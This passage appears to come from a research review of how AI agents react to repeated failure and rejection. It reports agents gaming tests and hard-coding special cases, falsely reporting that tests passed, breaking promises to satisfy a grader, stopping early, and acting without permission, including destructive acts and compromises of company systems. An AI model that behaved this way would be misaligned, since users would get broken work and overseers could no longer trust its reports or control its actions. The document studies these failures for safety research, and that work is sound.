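The most detailed evidence on repetition comes from *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had six models control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, with three versions of each. The tasks contain traps, hidden causes that make the obvious plan fail every time, whereas a slip such as a missed grasp may well go away on a second try. In one task, the key to a lock turns only counterclockwise, so an agent that keeps turning it clockwise will never open the lock. Xie and colleagues ran two scripts on every version. The script written to account for the hidden cause succeeded, and the one written without it failed.

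The agents received camera images as they worked, but weren't told whether they had succeeded until they ended the attempt or ran out of budget. They were given no other details about the result and could try up to twice more. GPT-6 Astra solved half the task versions on the first attempt and 73% of the rest within two more. But on four tasks with misleading shapes or weights, agents mostly repeated the choice that had made them fail.

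| Task | Hidden cause | What agents did | Success when they knew the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put cubes into a box | A clear lid covers the box | Removed the lid in 0 of 36 attempts | 3 of 4 |
| Slide a card off a shelf | One end is weighted and tips the card off | Led with the weighted end again in 10 of 11 retries | 9 of 9 |
| Stack four boxes | One is an empty carton that collapses | Had another collapse in 15 of 17 retries | 4 of 4 |
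| Put a phone into a box that fits | Clear end caps make the phone longer than it looks | Chose the right box in 8 of 35 attempts | 6 of 6 |

The failures with the card and the carton were obvious (the card fell off the shelf and the stack collapsed), but agents repeated them in about 90% of retries. The counts are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 62% to 98% for the card and 66% to 97% for the carton. The figure for the lid also needs some care because a third of the 36 attempts (four models, three versions of the task, three attempts each) were first attempts, when the agents had no failure to learn from.

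The last column comes almost entirely from Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two strongest models, while in three of the four rows the other figure also includes weaker models. The table may therefore overstate how much an explanation would help an average agent. The card task is the fairest comparison because both of its figures cover only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the difference there is just as large.

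The agents rarely repeated an attempt exactly. They typically changed the speed of a movement or shifted its target slightly, much as a coding agent might resubmit the right-to-left rule in `minutes` with new variable names. In one retry of the lid task, Opus 5.5 tried to lower a cube into the box, but the arm stopped 1.6 cm above its target. The agent decided that it had hit the front wall, so it moved the cube inward and tried again, but the arm stopped at the same height. The agent then released the cube and concluded that the cube was resting on the floor of the box. A fresh agent that knew about the lid lowered the empty gripper until it touched something, pushed the lid off and put the cubes in.

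### How much the rejection revealed

Xie and colleagues then varied the rejection. On eight of the tasks, they took each model's failed first attempts and gave fresh agents one retry, with each condition providing more information than the last.

| What the agent learned | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also how far the result was from the goal | 53% | 50% | 25% |
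| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

The measured distance, which works like a low score, helped the two stronger models somewhat but didn't help Sonnet 5.5. Knowing the cause helped all three much more, though Sonnet still failed in about 40% of its retries, partly because it often made mistakes in the repair. The samples are too small to interpret every difference. For example, Opus's drop from 93% to 83% is a difference of three runs out of 30.

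A bare "failed" is also weak evidence against a plan. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the task contains a trap, and that without a trap its plan would still fail half the time through slips. After n failures, the probability of a trap is

P = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ),

which comes to 18% after one failure, 31% after two and 47% after three. On these invented numbers, trying the same plan more carefully is a sensible response to the first rejection, and even after three, bad luck is still slightly more likely than a trap. A rejection that names the cause settles the matter at once.

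But the agents could see more than the verdict, including the card falling and the arm stopping twice at the same height. When the GPT and Opus agents missed a cause, they blamed a slip in 51% of those attempts and treated the odd observation as a normal part of the scene in 33%. So uninformative rejection explains only part of the repetition, and the rest came from misreading evidence the agents already had.

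Even when a loop rejects attempts without giving reasons, it can require the agent to change something important. Xie and colleagues wrote five rules for the agent's prompt. One requires the agent to write down its main choices after a failed attempt and change at least one of them, not just speed, force or a small offset. Others call for small, reversible tests before any action that is hard to undo, and for a fresh look at finished steps. With these rules, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 90% of the task versions within three attempts, up from 75%, and used about 30% fewer tokens. Its first-attempt success rose much less, from 47.5% to 52.5%, which suggests that the rules mostly improved retries. The rules were tested together, so the result doesn't show how much the rule about changing a choice contributed. A more elaborate system with a similar rule reached 84%. Deleting the failed attempts would have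 been a poor substitute, since agents that started fresh recovered less often than agents that kept their history.

### Repetition in long coding runs

Exact repetition is easier to find in long software projects. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 projects, such as writing a C compiler in Rust. It estimates that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. It tested 13 combinations of model and agent program five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 runs. In one run, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Runs with longer streaks of identical calls passed less often in three of the five main agent programs. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the streaks got longer.

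The streaks may be as much a symptom of trouble as a cause, since an agent on a hard project has more time to get stuck. Counting repeated calls can also mislead, because some are useful, such as rerunning the same tests after an edit. Immediate word-for-word retries were rare, at 1.3% or less in every program. But in the open-source program Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls duplicated one from earlier in the run, compared with 4% in Claude Code.

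A builder could start by flagging any call that the agent repeats when neither the files nor the result has changed since the last time. This would catch the 877 identical calls if nothing else happened between them, but not an agent that keeps pushing a cube onto a lid from slightly different angles. To catch that agent, the builder would have to log the choices behind each attempt.

### Stopping while there is work left

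Desai and colleagues also studied why runs failed. They had GPT-5.5 read the records of 526 failed runs from ten of the projects, then used a fixed set of rules to give each run one label.

| Main reason for failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The code didn't work | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped early | 40 | 7.6% |
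| The agent checked its work badly | 21 | 4.0% |

Most of these runs failed in ordinary ways. The 7.6% for early stops is probably too low, though, because the classification rules give priority to reward hacking, bad checking and broken code. If an agent quit with a half-finished compiler, its run could easily be counted in the first row.

The mix of failures depended on both the model and the program around it. GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest share of early stops, at 15% of its failures, and reward hacking made up 24%. When the same model ran in Terminus 2, reward hacking made up 57% of its failures (24 of 42). Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had no failures from reward hacking, but 20% came from bad checking, the highest share for any combination. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each agent stopped early across all its runs. The agents also didn't know their time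 limits, so they couldn't judge what they gave up by stopping.

Bad checking can make an agent confident enough to stop early. In one run, Opus 4.7 had to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a browser. Its own test script reported 34,212 passes and no failures, so the agent submitted its work. The official tests also included invalid programs that the interpreter should have refused but the agent's script had silently accepted. GPT-5.5 found some weakness in checking in 524 of the 526 failed runs, so weak checking alone is a nearly useless warning sign.

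Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a similar pattern seen while training and evaluating such agents. The agent guesses what the evaluation will test, writes a couple of easy tests of its own, and declares the task done when they pass. For `minutes`, it might test only "45m" and "2h" and finish without trying any input that contains a colon. Fu argues that this isn't reward hacking, because the agent doesn't hard-code answers or tamper with anything. It meets a standard it chose for itself, which is lower than the user's.

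This is a practitioner's observation, without rates, and it describes agents that stop after a success rather than a rejection, so repeated failure can't be the only cause of early stopping. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which a Qwen agent with a research task wrote a hypothesis, ran no experiment, and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds by saying it was ready for the next instruction. Nothing had gone wrong before it stopped, and its message had none of the distress that Gemma expresses after many rejections, which the next section covers.

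Fu reports that a crude forced loop, which makes the agent keep working, helps a lot. But a forced loop rejects every decision to stop, including the correct ones. If the tests for `minutes` required "2h" to give both 120 and 121, the loop would push the agent to take a shortcut instead of honestly reporting failure. Builders should find out which of the agent's stops were mistakes before adding a forced loop.

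### A test for early stops

Whether an agent reported its result honestly is a separate question from whether it should have stopped. In one of the early stops in SWE-Marathon, Opus 4.7 submitted a C compiler as final near the end of its time, with 778 of 780 visible tests passing. If its message named the two failing tests, it reported the failure honestly. Whether it was right to stop depends on whether it could have fixed them in the time left.

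To check whether the agent reported honestly, the builder compares its final message with the log and the actual state of the work. To check whether it stopped too soon, the builder can save a copy of the work when the agent stops, then have an agent continue from that copy several times with the same tools and permissions and only the remaining budget. If any continuation produces a real fix, the original agent stopped too soon. At `minutes`, for example, an agent that stopped after its second attempt and reported accurately would have been honest but would have stopped too soon, because a third attempt could have found the left-to-right rule.

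The continuations need held-out tests, or a shortcut would count as proof that the work was possible. They also need the original permissions, since an agent that stopped because it lacked access may have been right to stop, even if another agent could finish by ignoring the restriction. If every continuation fails, a better agent may still be able to do the task. A known solution that works within the same permissions would show that the task is possible.

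Measuring an agent's judgement more generally requires matched pairs of tasks, one the agent can finish and one it can't. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made such pairs by running three models on ordinary tasks, then removing the tools that every successful run had used. People checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that over 94% of those checked were impossible. Nine models then had to decide, before starting, whether each task was feasible. The share of impossible tasks they wrongly chose to continue with ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B.

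That figure should be read alongside how often agents wrongly refuse tasks, because an agent that refused every task would score a perfect 0%. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) measured both errors on planning puzzles. Its agents recognised only 32 of 360 impossible cases (8.9%), but they wrongly declared a solvable puzzle impossible in only 1 of 1,440. These agents nearly always erred by carrying on, whereas Fu's agents and the Qwen agent quit too soon. A builder therefore can't assume that a model will tend towards the same error on every kind of task.

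The balance between stopping too early and persisting too long also depends on how many tasks are impossible. Suppose a cautious agent stops on 90% of impossible tasks and 30% of solvable ones, while a persistent agent stops on 60% of impossible tasks and 5% of solvable ones. If 10 of every 100 tasks are impossible, the cautious agent makes 9 justified stops and 27 premature ones, while the persistent agent makes 6 and about 5. The cautious agent would score better on a test with only impossible tasks, but it would leave far more solvable tasks unfinished in ordinary use.

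Some premature stops can still be worth accepting if stopping early saves enough tokens. *BAGEN* (2026) ended runs as soon as the model predicted that it couldn't finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs would have used, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but also had the highest rate of false aborts, at 6.6%.

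### Acting without permission

Users often post about agents that overstep. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a searchable collection of 3,607 of these reports from public sources such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted them into categories.

| What the report describes | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| An overeager agent | 1,566 | 43% |
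| Misalignment of some other kind | 1,555 | 43% |
| A destructive act | 622 | 17% |
| Sycophancy towards the user | 328 | 9% |
| Access without permission | 237 | 7% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6% |
| Faked metrics | 87 | 2% |
| Too much exploration | 84 | 2% |
| Messages sent without permission | 73 | 2% |
| Misused credentials | 49 | 1% |
| Tampering with tests | 45 | 1% |
| An agent that modified itself | 24 | under 1% |
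| A backdoor hidden by the agent | 15 | under 1% |

One report can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. An accompanying essay with the same title describes overeagerness as pursuing the user's task to the point of overriding permissions or safeguards, which is close to overstepping permission. The essay treats the whole collection as examples of reward hacking, but the classifier gave that label to only 6% of the reports. About 79% of the incidents caused negligible or minor harm, and 121 caused severe harm.

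These reports are unverified, as stated in the collection's description. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a session where nothing went wrong, and nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from, so the counts can't give a rate of overstepping. They also don't show that earlier failures caused the agent to overstep. To establish that, a researcher would need the full logs, including what the loop had rejected, and a comparison with similar sessions where nothing had failed.

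METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller but has better records. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, so the list partly reflects which companies publish their incidents. In 25 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

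OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns that contributed to the company's models compromising systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026.

Researchers have to check permission at every action to measure how often agents overstep. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) does this in 47 simulated cases where an agent helps a patient obtain care, for example by ordering a walker. The agent deals with insurers, clinics and suppliers, some of which are slow to respond, and it needs the patient's consent before it shares medical records. Across 14 models, 921 of 1,974 runs achieved everything the patient needed. In 164 of those (18%), the agent had acted without a required permission, which a check of the outcome alone would have missed.

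Every case had a route that broke no rules. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models that route, the share of runs that succeeded without any violation rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Most of the gain came from finishing more cases, but the models also broke fewer rules. Among completed runs, the share with a violation fell from 22% and 16% to at most 8.5% and 2.8%. The route told the agents when to get permission, which is far more help than most builders could provide. Still, the result suggests that some overstepping happens because the agent doesn't know an allowed way to finish, and that a refusal that points to one may prevent more overstepping than a bare "no".

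## What changes inside the model, and what training can do

There are four plausible explanations for why a model might become more likely to take a shortcut as the record of rejections grows. Each calls for a different remedy, so it matters to builders which one is right.

### Four explanations for a late shortcut

The simplest explanation is that the agent runs out of legitimate ideas. Suppose an agent working on `minutes` has tried every reading of "1:30" it can think of. It may then write a special case because it has nothing left to try, even though it is no more willing to cheat than at the start. If so, a good hint should prevent the shortcut, and the tone of the rejections should make no difference.

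The agent might instead be continuing a pattern. Language models first learn to predict text, and in most text one failure makes another more likely. If this is the cause, errors inserted by an experimenter should do as much harm as the agent's own, and restarting without those errors in the context should undo the harm. This explains repetition and falling accuracy better than it explains cheating, because a run of honest failures most naturally continues with another honest failure.

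Reinforcement learning is another possible cause. If training rewarded the model whenever its code passed the tests, it also rewarded any shortcut the tests didn't catch. The model might then learn to cheat on its first attempt, or to try an honest solution first and cheat only if that fails. If this is the cause, cheating should become more common as training goes on, and it should depend on what the model has learned about the checker.

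Finally, repeated failure may produce an internal state that affects the model somewhat as desperation affects a person. If so, researchers should be able to measure the state, see it rise before the model takes a shortcut, and change how often the model takes shortcuts by altering the state without changing the prompt.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and most experiments on behaviour can't separate them. In Vaid's experiment, for example, the agents that cheated after seeing six teammates fail may have been continuing a pattern, but they may also have concluded that no honest solution existed. Researchers have therefore started to look inside the models and compare models at different stages of training.

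### How to find an emotion vector

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment it processes. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many concepts correspond roughly to a direction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that correspond to 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

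They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, and recorded the model's activations on these stories. The vector for an emotion e is then

vₑ = (average activation in stories about e) − (average activation across all the emotions).

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, since these have little to do with emotion. They measured desperation in a new text by calculating how far the model's activations pointed along the "desperate" vector.

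The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one check, a user mentions taking Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams changes. As the dose becomes dangerous, the "afraid" vector gets stronger and "calm" gets weaker.

Steering means adding such a vector to the activations while the model works. With h for the activations at one layer, L for their typical length and s for the chosen strength,

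h′ = h + s × L × (vₑ ÷ |vₑ|).

At a strength of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change. A negative strength steers the model away from the emotion. The prompt stays the same, so any consistent change in behaviour comes from the added vector.

### The "desperate" vector during a failing run

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes a run in which Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" vector was weak during that attempt, grew stronger after each failure and spiked when Claude considered cheating. Claude had noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, so it could pass the tests with a fast method that wouldn't work on lists in general. The vector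 subsided once this shortcut passed.

The researchers steered the model on a set of similar impossible tasks, because one run can't show whether desperation caused the shortcut or merely accompanied it. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. The tasks were the same, so a lack of legitimate ideas can't fully explain the cheating.

The model's text did not reliably show what was happening inside it. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more and wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. A builder who scans transcripts for signs of frustration would miss the cheating in those composed runs.

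The study covers only one model, and because steering is artificial, it may overstate how much the model's own fluctuations affect its behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything. It uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns that influence behaviour in some of the ways that emotions influence people.

Sofroniew and colleagues also did not find a lasting mood inside the model. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story in the middle of a conversation, for instance, they reflect the character's emotions and may then return to reflecting Claude's own situation. But the model can refer back to earlier parts of its context, so at each attempt it can reconstruct something like desperation from the record of failures. If that is how the state builds up, starting a new context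 without that record should remove it.

### An emotion or a description of the situation

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the "desperate" vector may track a situation people would describe in emotional language, such as having no way forward, rather than an emotion. If so, the model might cheat because cheating tends to follow such situations in its training text, and the vector would be a by-product.

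Peiris draws on Anthropic's findings about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which in one episode tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its genuine attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial version of the problem, and spiked briefly when it doubted this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. The vectors thus tracked whether the model had a plan, regardless of whether the plan was good.

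Another of those findings is that steering a model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common in tests, while steering it towards negative ones made them rarer, so simply cheering a model up may backfire. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds the objection from psychology that human emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while the vectors in Claude influence its output without doing this.

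A small replication had trouble separating the emotions. *When Coding Agents Get Frustrated*, a hobbyist's write-up, describes emotion vectors made from a few short text snippets in open coding models. In the smallest model, "desperate" rose from 0.36 to 0.58 between the first and last of five increasingly discouraging prompts, but "calm" also rose, from 0.27 to 0.49. The vectors probably measured something broader, such as failing code. In the last round of tests, steering did not improve results for any of three models, but with only four tasks per condition, the tests could easily have missed a real effect.

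The dispute matters to builders mainly because it affects which remedy to choose. A reassuring tone might reduce the cheating if an emotion causes it, but if the situation causes it, reassurance will do little unless the agent also gets an acceptable way to proceed.

### "Task badness" in three open models

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the best replication so far. Three open models wrote stories about 50 tasks, such as merging old code or reviving a sourdough starter. The task went well in half the conditions and badly in the other half. The models were told not to name any emotion or say outright how the task was going, and no story involved cheating. The difference between the average activations in the two kinds of story is a vector that the researchers call task badness.

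To check that task badness responded to failure, researchers gave the models a sentence saying that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures and levelled off at about ten. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect.

They then followed Qwen3.6-27B through runs on an ImpossibleBench task with conflicting tests. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test file, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of activation length. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 percentage points over the matching turns. After the model cheated, task badness peaked at 6.5%, then fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on a solvable task. When the model kept failing without cheating, it stayed at 5.6%.

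This looks much like the pattern in Claude, but the level of task badness alone would be a poor warning sign of cheating, because 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. A rise in task badness within a run was more informative. Using it to choose between one cheating run and one honest run would pick out the cheating one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

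On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, steering it by −0.25 along the task-badness vector lowered the rate to 39%. Steering it away from desperation by the same amount lowered the rate only to 64%, and steering in a random direction had no effect. Stronger steering reduced cheating further, but for a bad reason.

| Steering away from task badness | Runs with cheating | Replies to a rejection that noted the contradiction, in runs without cheating |
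|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

With steering at −0.5, the agent no longer recognised its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after being told that the test had failed. These false reports replaced the shortcuts, so a builder who measured only cheating would have chosen this setting as the best of the three.

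With steering at −0.25, the agent still identified the contradiction between the tests, and in the runs without cheating it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. On another task, with steering in the opposite direction, it identified the contradiction just as often but stopped trying honest fixes sooner. Steering therefore mostly changed how long the agent kept trying honest fixes, and had little effect on whether it recognized that they couldn't work.

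The researchers also split the vector into a part that overlaps with emotions and a remainder that describes the task. With pushes of equal size, the emotional part lowered cheating to 33%, while the remainder lowered it only to 70%. This is some evidence against the idea that emotion is just a by-product, although Peiris could reply that the emotion vectors are themselves proxies for situations.

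Task badness probably explains only some of the natural cheating, because the pushes that had an effect were about ten times larger than the natural rise. On a task where Qwen cheated in 41% of runs, a push of +0.125 (12.5% of the activations' length) raised the rate to 75%. If the effect is proportional, the natural rise of 2.3 points would add only about six percentage points to the cheating rate. The true effect may be larger, since the researchers pushed at only one layer.

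The other two models fit the pattern less well. Gemma-4-31B cheated in 42% of unsteered runs on its ImpossibleBench task, 56% when steered towards task badness and 20% when steered more strongly away from it. Steering made no difference on a business task where the agent could copy a competitor's work, perhaps because the instructions didn't clearly forbid this. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high both when the model cheated and when it failed honestly, so it could be used to detect trouble but not to predict cheating. These results come from only one or two tasks per model.

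A gentler form of steering may avoid some of the side effects. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used a vector that separates reasoning about cheating from reasoning that declines to cheat. They intervened only when the activations went past a threshold τ along that vector. With v for the vector scaled to length 1 and p for how far h points along it, the rule is

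h′ = h − max(0, p − τ) × v.

The method changes nothing below the threshold, so most of the model's reasoning stays the same. It reportedly reduced reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B considerably, without a similar loss of ability. It needs direct access to the activations, which builders have if they run an open model themselves but not if they use a model through a company's API.

### Pressure in words

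Most builders can influence a model only through text, and it is less clear that text alone creates this kind of pressure. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small, impossible coding tasks under three conditions: no pressure, repeated failure, and a threat of shutdown. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs. In the planned analysis, no effect of pressure remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Each model did only 40 runs per condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

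In their reasoning, GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek recognised the contradiction in 95% of runs, so confusion is an unlikely cause of their cheating. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests, none of seven models cheated in 280 runs, and half of those runs were under the repeated-failure condition. This fits the training explanation better than the desperation one. The models seem to have treated passing the tests as the goal until they were told otherwise.

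In AgentPressureBench, by contrast, agents exploited the labels much sooner when users pushed harder. But these users were asking for a higher score, so pushing harder may also have given the agents a stronger impression that the score was what mattered.

### Gemma and the scripted "no"

Google's Gemma models show the clearest change in what models write after rejection. *Gemma Needs Help* describes tests with scripted rejections, sometimes seven over eight turns. Many of the questions were number puzzles with no solution. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the frustration in each response from 0 to 10, and a second judge's score was within one point 78% of the time.

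Gemma 27B's mean score for negative emotion rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or higher, which indicates strong negative emotion. Google's Gemini models also showed distress, but the rate was below 1% in every other model family. In the most extreme cases, Gemma stopped making sense and filled its answers with sad faces.

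To find out where this came from, the researchers compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the tuned versions that developers release as assistants. They took frustrated responses by Gemma, cut them off early, paraphrased them, and had each model write the rest. When the opening was still neutral, 6% of tuned Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2% for base Gemma and 0% for the tuned versions of Qwen and OLMo.

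The base models of Qwen, OLMo and Gemma had broadly similar tendencies to sound frustrated after failure, so models seem to learn some of this tendency from human text. Later training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. This experiment didn't test whether the same is true of shortcuts, but if it is, builders could expect models that learned from similar text to differ greatly in their tendency to take shortcuts.

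A small amount of training cut the share of Gemma's highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. The researchers first added reassuring sentences to the prompts, which lowered the mean frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2 but still left 10.5% of responses at 5 or above. They kept the calmest of these responses, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired 280 of the responses with frustrated ones to the same puzzles. They then trained Gemma on the pairs using direct preference optimisation, which made the calm response in each pair more likely relative to the frustrated one. Frustration also fell on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

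The contrast between good and bad responses seems to have been essential, because training Gemma only to imitate 650 calm responses didn't work. The successful method still didn't teach Gemma to recover once it was distressed. When the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of a very distressed response, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

All these scores measure language, so they don't show whether a frustrated Gemma takes more shortcuts or whether the retrained one takes fewer. Results from Gemma 4 suggest that a model can sound calmer and still cheat. When testers repeated the rejections on Gemma 4, its frustration rose a little, but they couldn't provoke the breakdowns they had seen in Gemma 3, even after inserting frustrated replies into its history. Yet Gemma-4-31B is the model that cheated in 42% of runs on its impossible task.

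### Training on test results that are sometimes wrong

Training can also change how readily a model gives in to a faulty rejection. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cobalt, a training method for models that write code over several attempts. A model first generates histories, each with up to three programs and their test results. During training, the model then receives part of a history, writes the next program and is rewarded for correct code. This takes less compute than generating a new conversation for every training step, and it improved both small models in the study.

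To see how the models responded to false feedback, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected results of two visible tests. For `minutes`, the swapped tests would require "45m" to give 120 and "2h" to give 45. No correct program can pass either test. After each attempt, they showed the model one failed test, which might be a swapped one. They kept a set of correct tests hidden.

All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse on the hidden tests after revising their programs than on their first attempt. For most of them, the largest drop came right after the first false rejection, so the harm didn't depend on a long series of rejections. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit the latest result, then undo the damage when the next result was correct, while Claude kept getting worse.

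The researchers counted a revision as reward hacking if the new program passed all the correct visible tests and a swapped test that the old program had just failed.

| Model | Before training | After training | After training that included false results |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

The increase after ordinary training more likely came from the test results used in training than from greater skill. Those results were always correct, so acting on them always helped, and the model never had to learn when to distrust one. Skill could explain part of the increase, since a better programmer is better at satisfying any test. But Qwen's success rate on ordinary problems rose by only about a fifth, from 47.4% to 56.9%, while its count nearly quadrupled.

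The last column supports this. Chen and colleagues replaced the final test result in the stored histories with a false one, which produced several thousand extra training examples with little extra work. After training on these examples, Qwen went from solving 47.7% of the altered problems at the start to 50.5% after eight revisions. When trained without them, it fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. It lost a little accuracy on one set of ordinary problems, so learning to resist false rejections reduced its ordinary performance slightly at most.

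In some of these revisions, the model was not knowingly breaking the task. In most of the models, the most common kind of revision was a program that solved a different problem, apparently because the model had decided it had misread the original. This is an understandable reaction to a failed test, and it remained the main failure, or close to it, in both retrained models. Users may also find it harder to spot than a line that returns 120 for exactly "45m".

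### Training models to please the grader

Cobalt shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen the response to a test result. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues asked in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) whether reinforcement learning also makes models act to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. This is hard to see from ordinary behaviour, because a model acting to satisfy the grader and one acting to help the user do the same things whenever the grader rewards helpful work.

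The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The measure is the difference

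(promises broken when the grader rewards completion) − (promises broken when the grader rewards honesty).

The difference should be negative for a model that follows its developers and positive for one that follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise in 40% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded completion and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 16 points. A late version broke it in 87% and 9% of runs, respectively, a difference of 78 points.

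The late version could evidently keep its promise, but whether it did depended on what it predicted would earn reward. Tests on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, gave similar results. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, although the trend varied between sets. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, specifically to reward-hack raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

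This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a tendency to satisfy the checker before any rejection. That tendency could explain why a third of Vaid's agents, after being told that passing work is accepted, cheated in the first round. A rejection may then matter mostly as a sign that the honest solution won't earn the reward. However, the o3 versions in the experiment lacked the safety training that released models get, and the experiment didn't include repeated rejections.

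Teaching a model good principles beforehand may not be enough to prevent cheating. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their rule-trained models for reward hacking, the models still cheated on impossible tasks afterwards. It seems safer to fix the tasks that reward cheating than to rely on earlier training.

### Whether calm training hides the cause

Developers could also train models not to show distress, as the Gemma researchers did. Anthropic warns that such training may remove the words but leave the internal representations in place, which would teach the model to mask them. The builder would then lose a warning sign without any reduction in the behaviour itself. Claude's composed text under "desperate" steering shows that the behaviour can occur without visible distress.

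The training seems to have changed Gemma's internal processing as well as its wording. Retraining only layers 40 onward did little to reduce the distress, while retraining only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as retraining all of them. The researchers also found weaker signs of negative emotion inside the retrained model, even when it processed highly frustrated text. They caution that stronger models may be better at keeping an internal state out of their output, and they advise particular care with training that targets a model's written reasoning.

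A calmer model could also be worse at noticing that it has failed, as Qwen was under the strongest steering. With that steering, Qwen still solved the possible version of its task in all 20 runs, so an ordinary coding benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem. Steering and training are different interventions, and nobody has shown that training a model to be calmer has this effect. But a developer can easily check for it by giving the retrained model some impossible tasks and recording how often it cheats and whether it correctly reports which tests failed.

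To address the cause, training would have to change what the model learns to do when honest work fails. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues point out that if a shortcut both ends the pressure and earns a reward, reinforcement learning on impossible tasks could strengthen the model's tendency to take shortcuts under pressure. Developers can weaken this tendency by removing faulty tasks from training, or by rewarding the model for clearly reporting that the tests contradict each other. Anthropic suggests starting earlier, by including more examples of resilience under pressure in the pretraining text. No experiment has yet compared how these options affect what agents do after repeated rejection.

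## Writing the instructions and the feedback, and limiting access to tests

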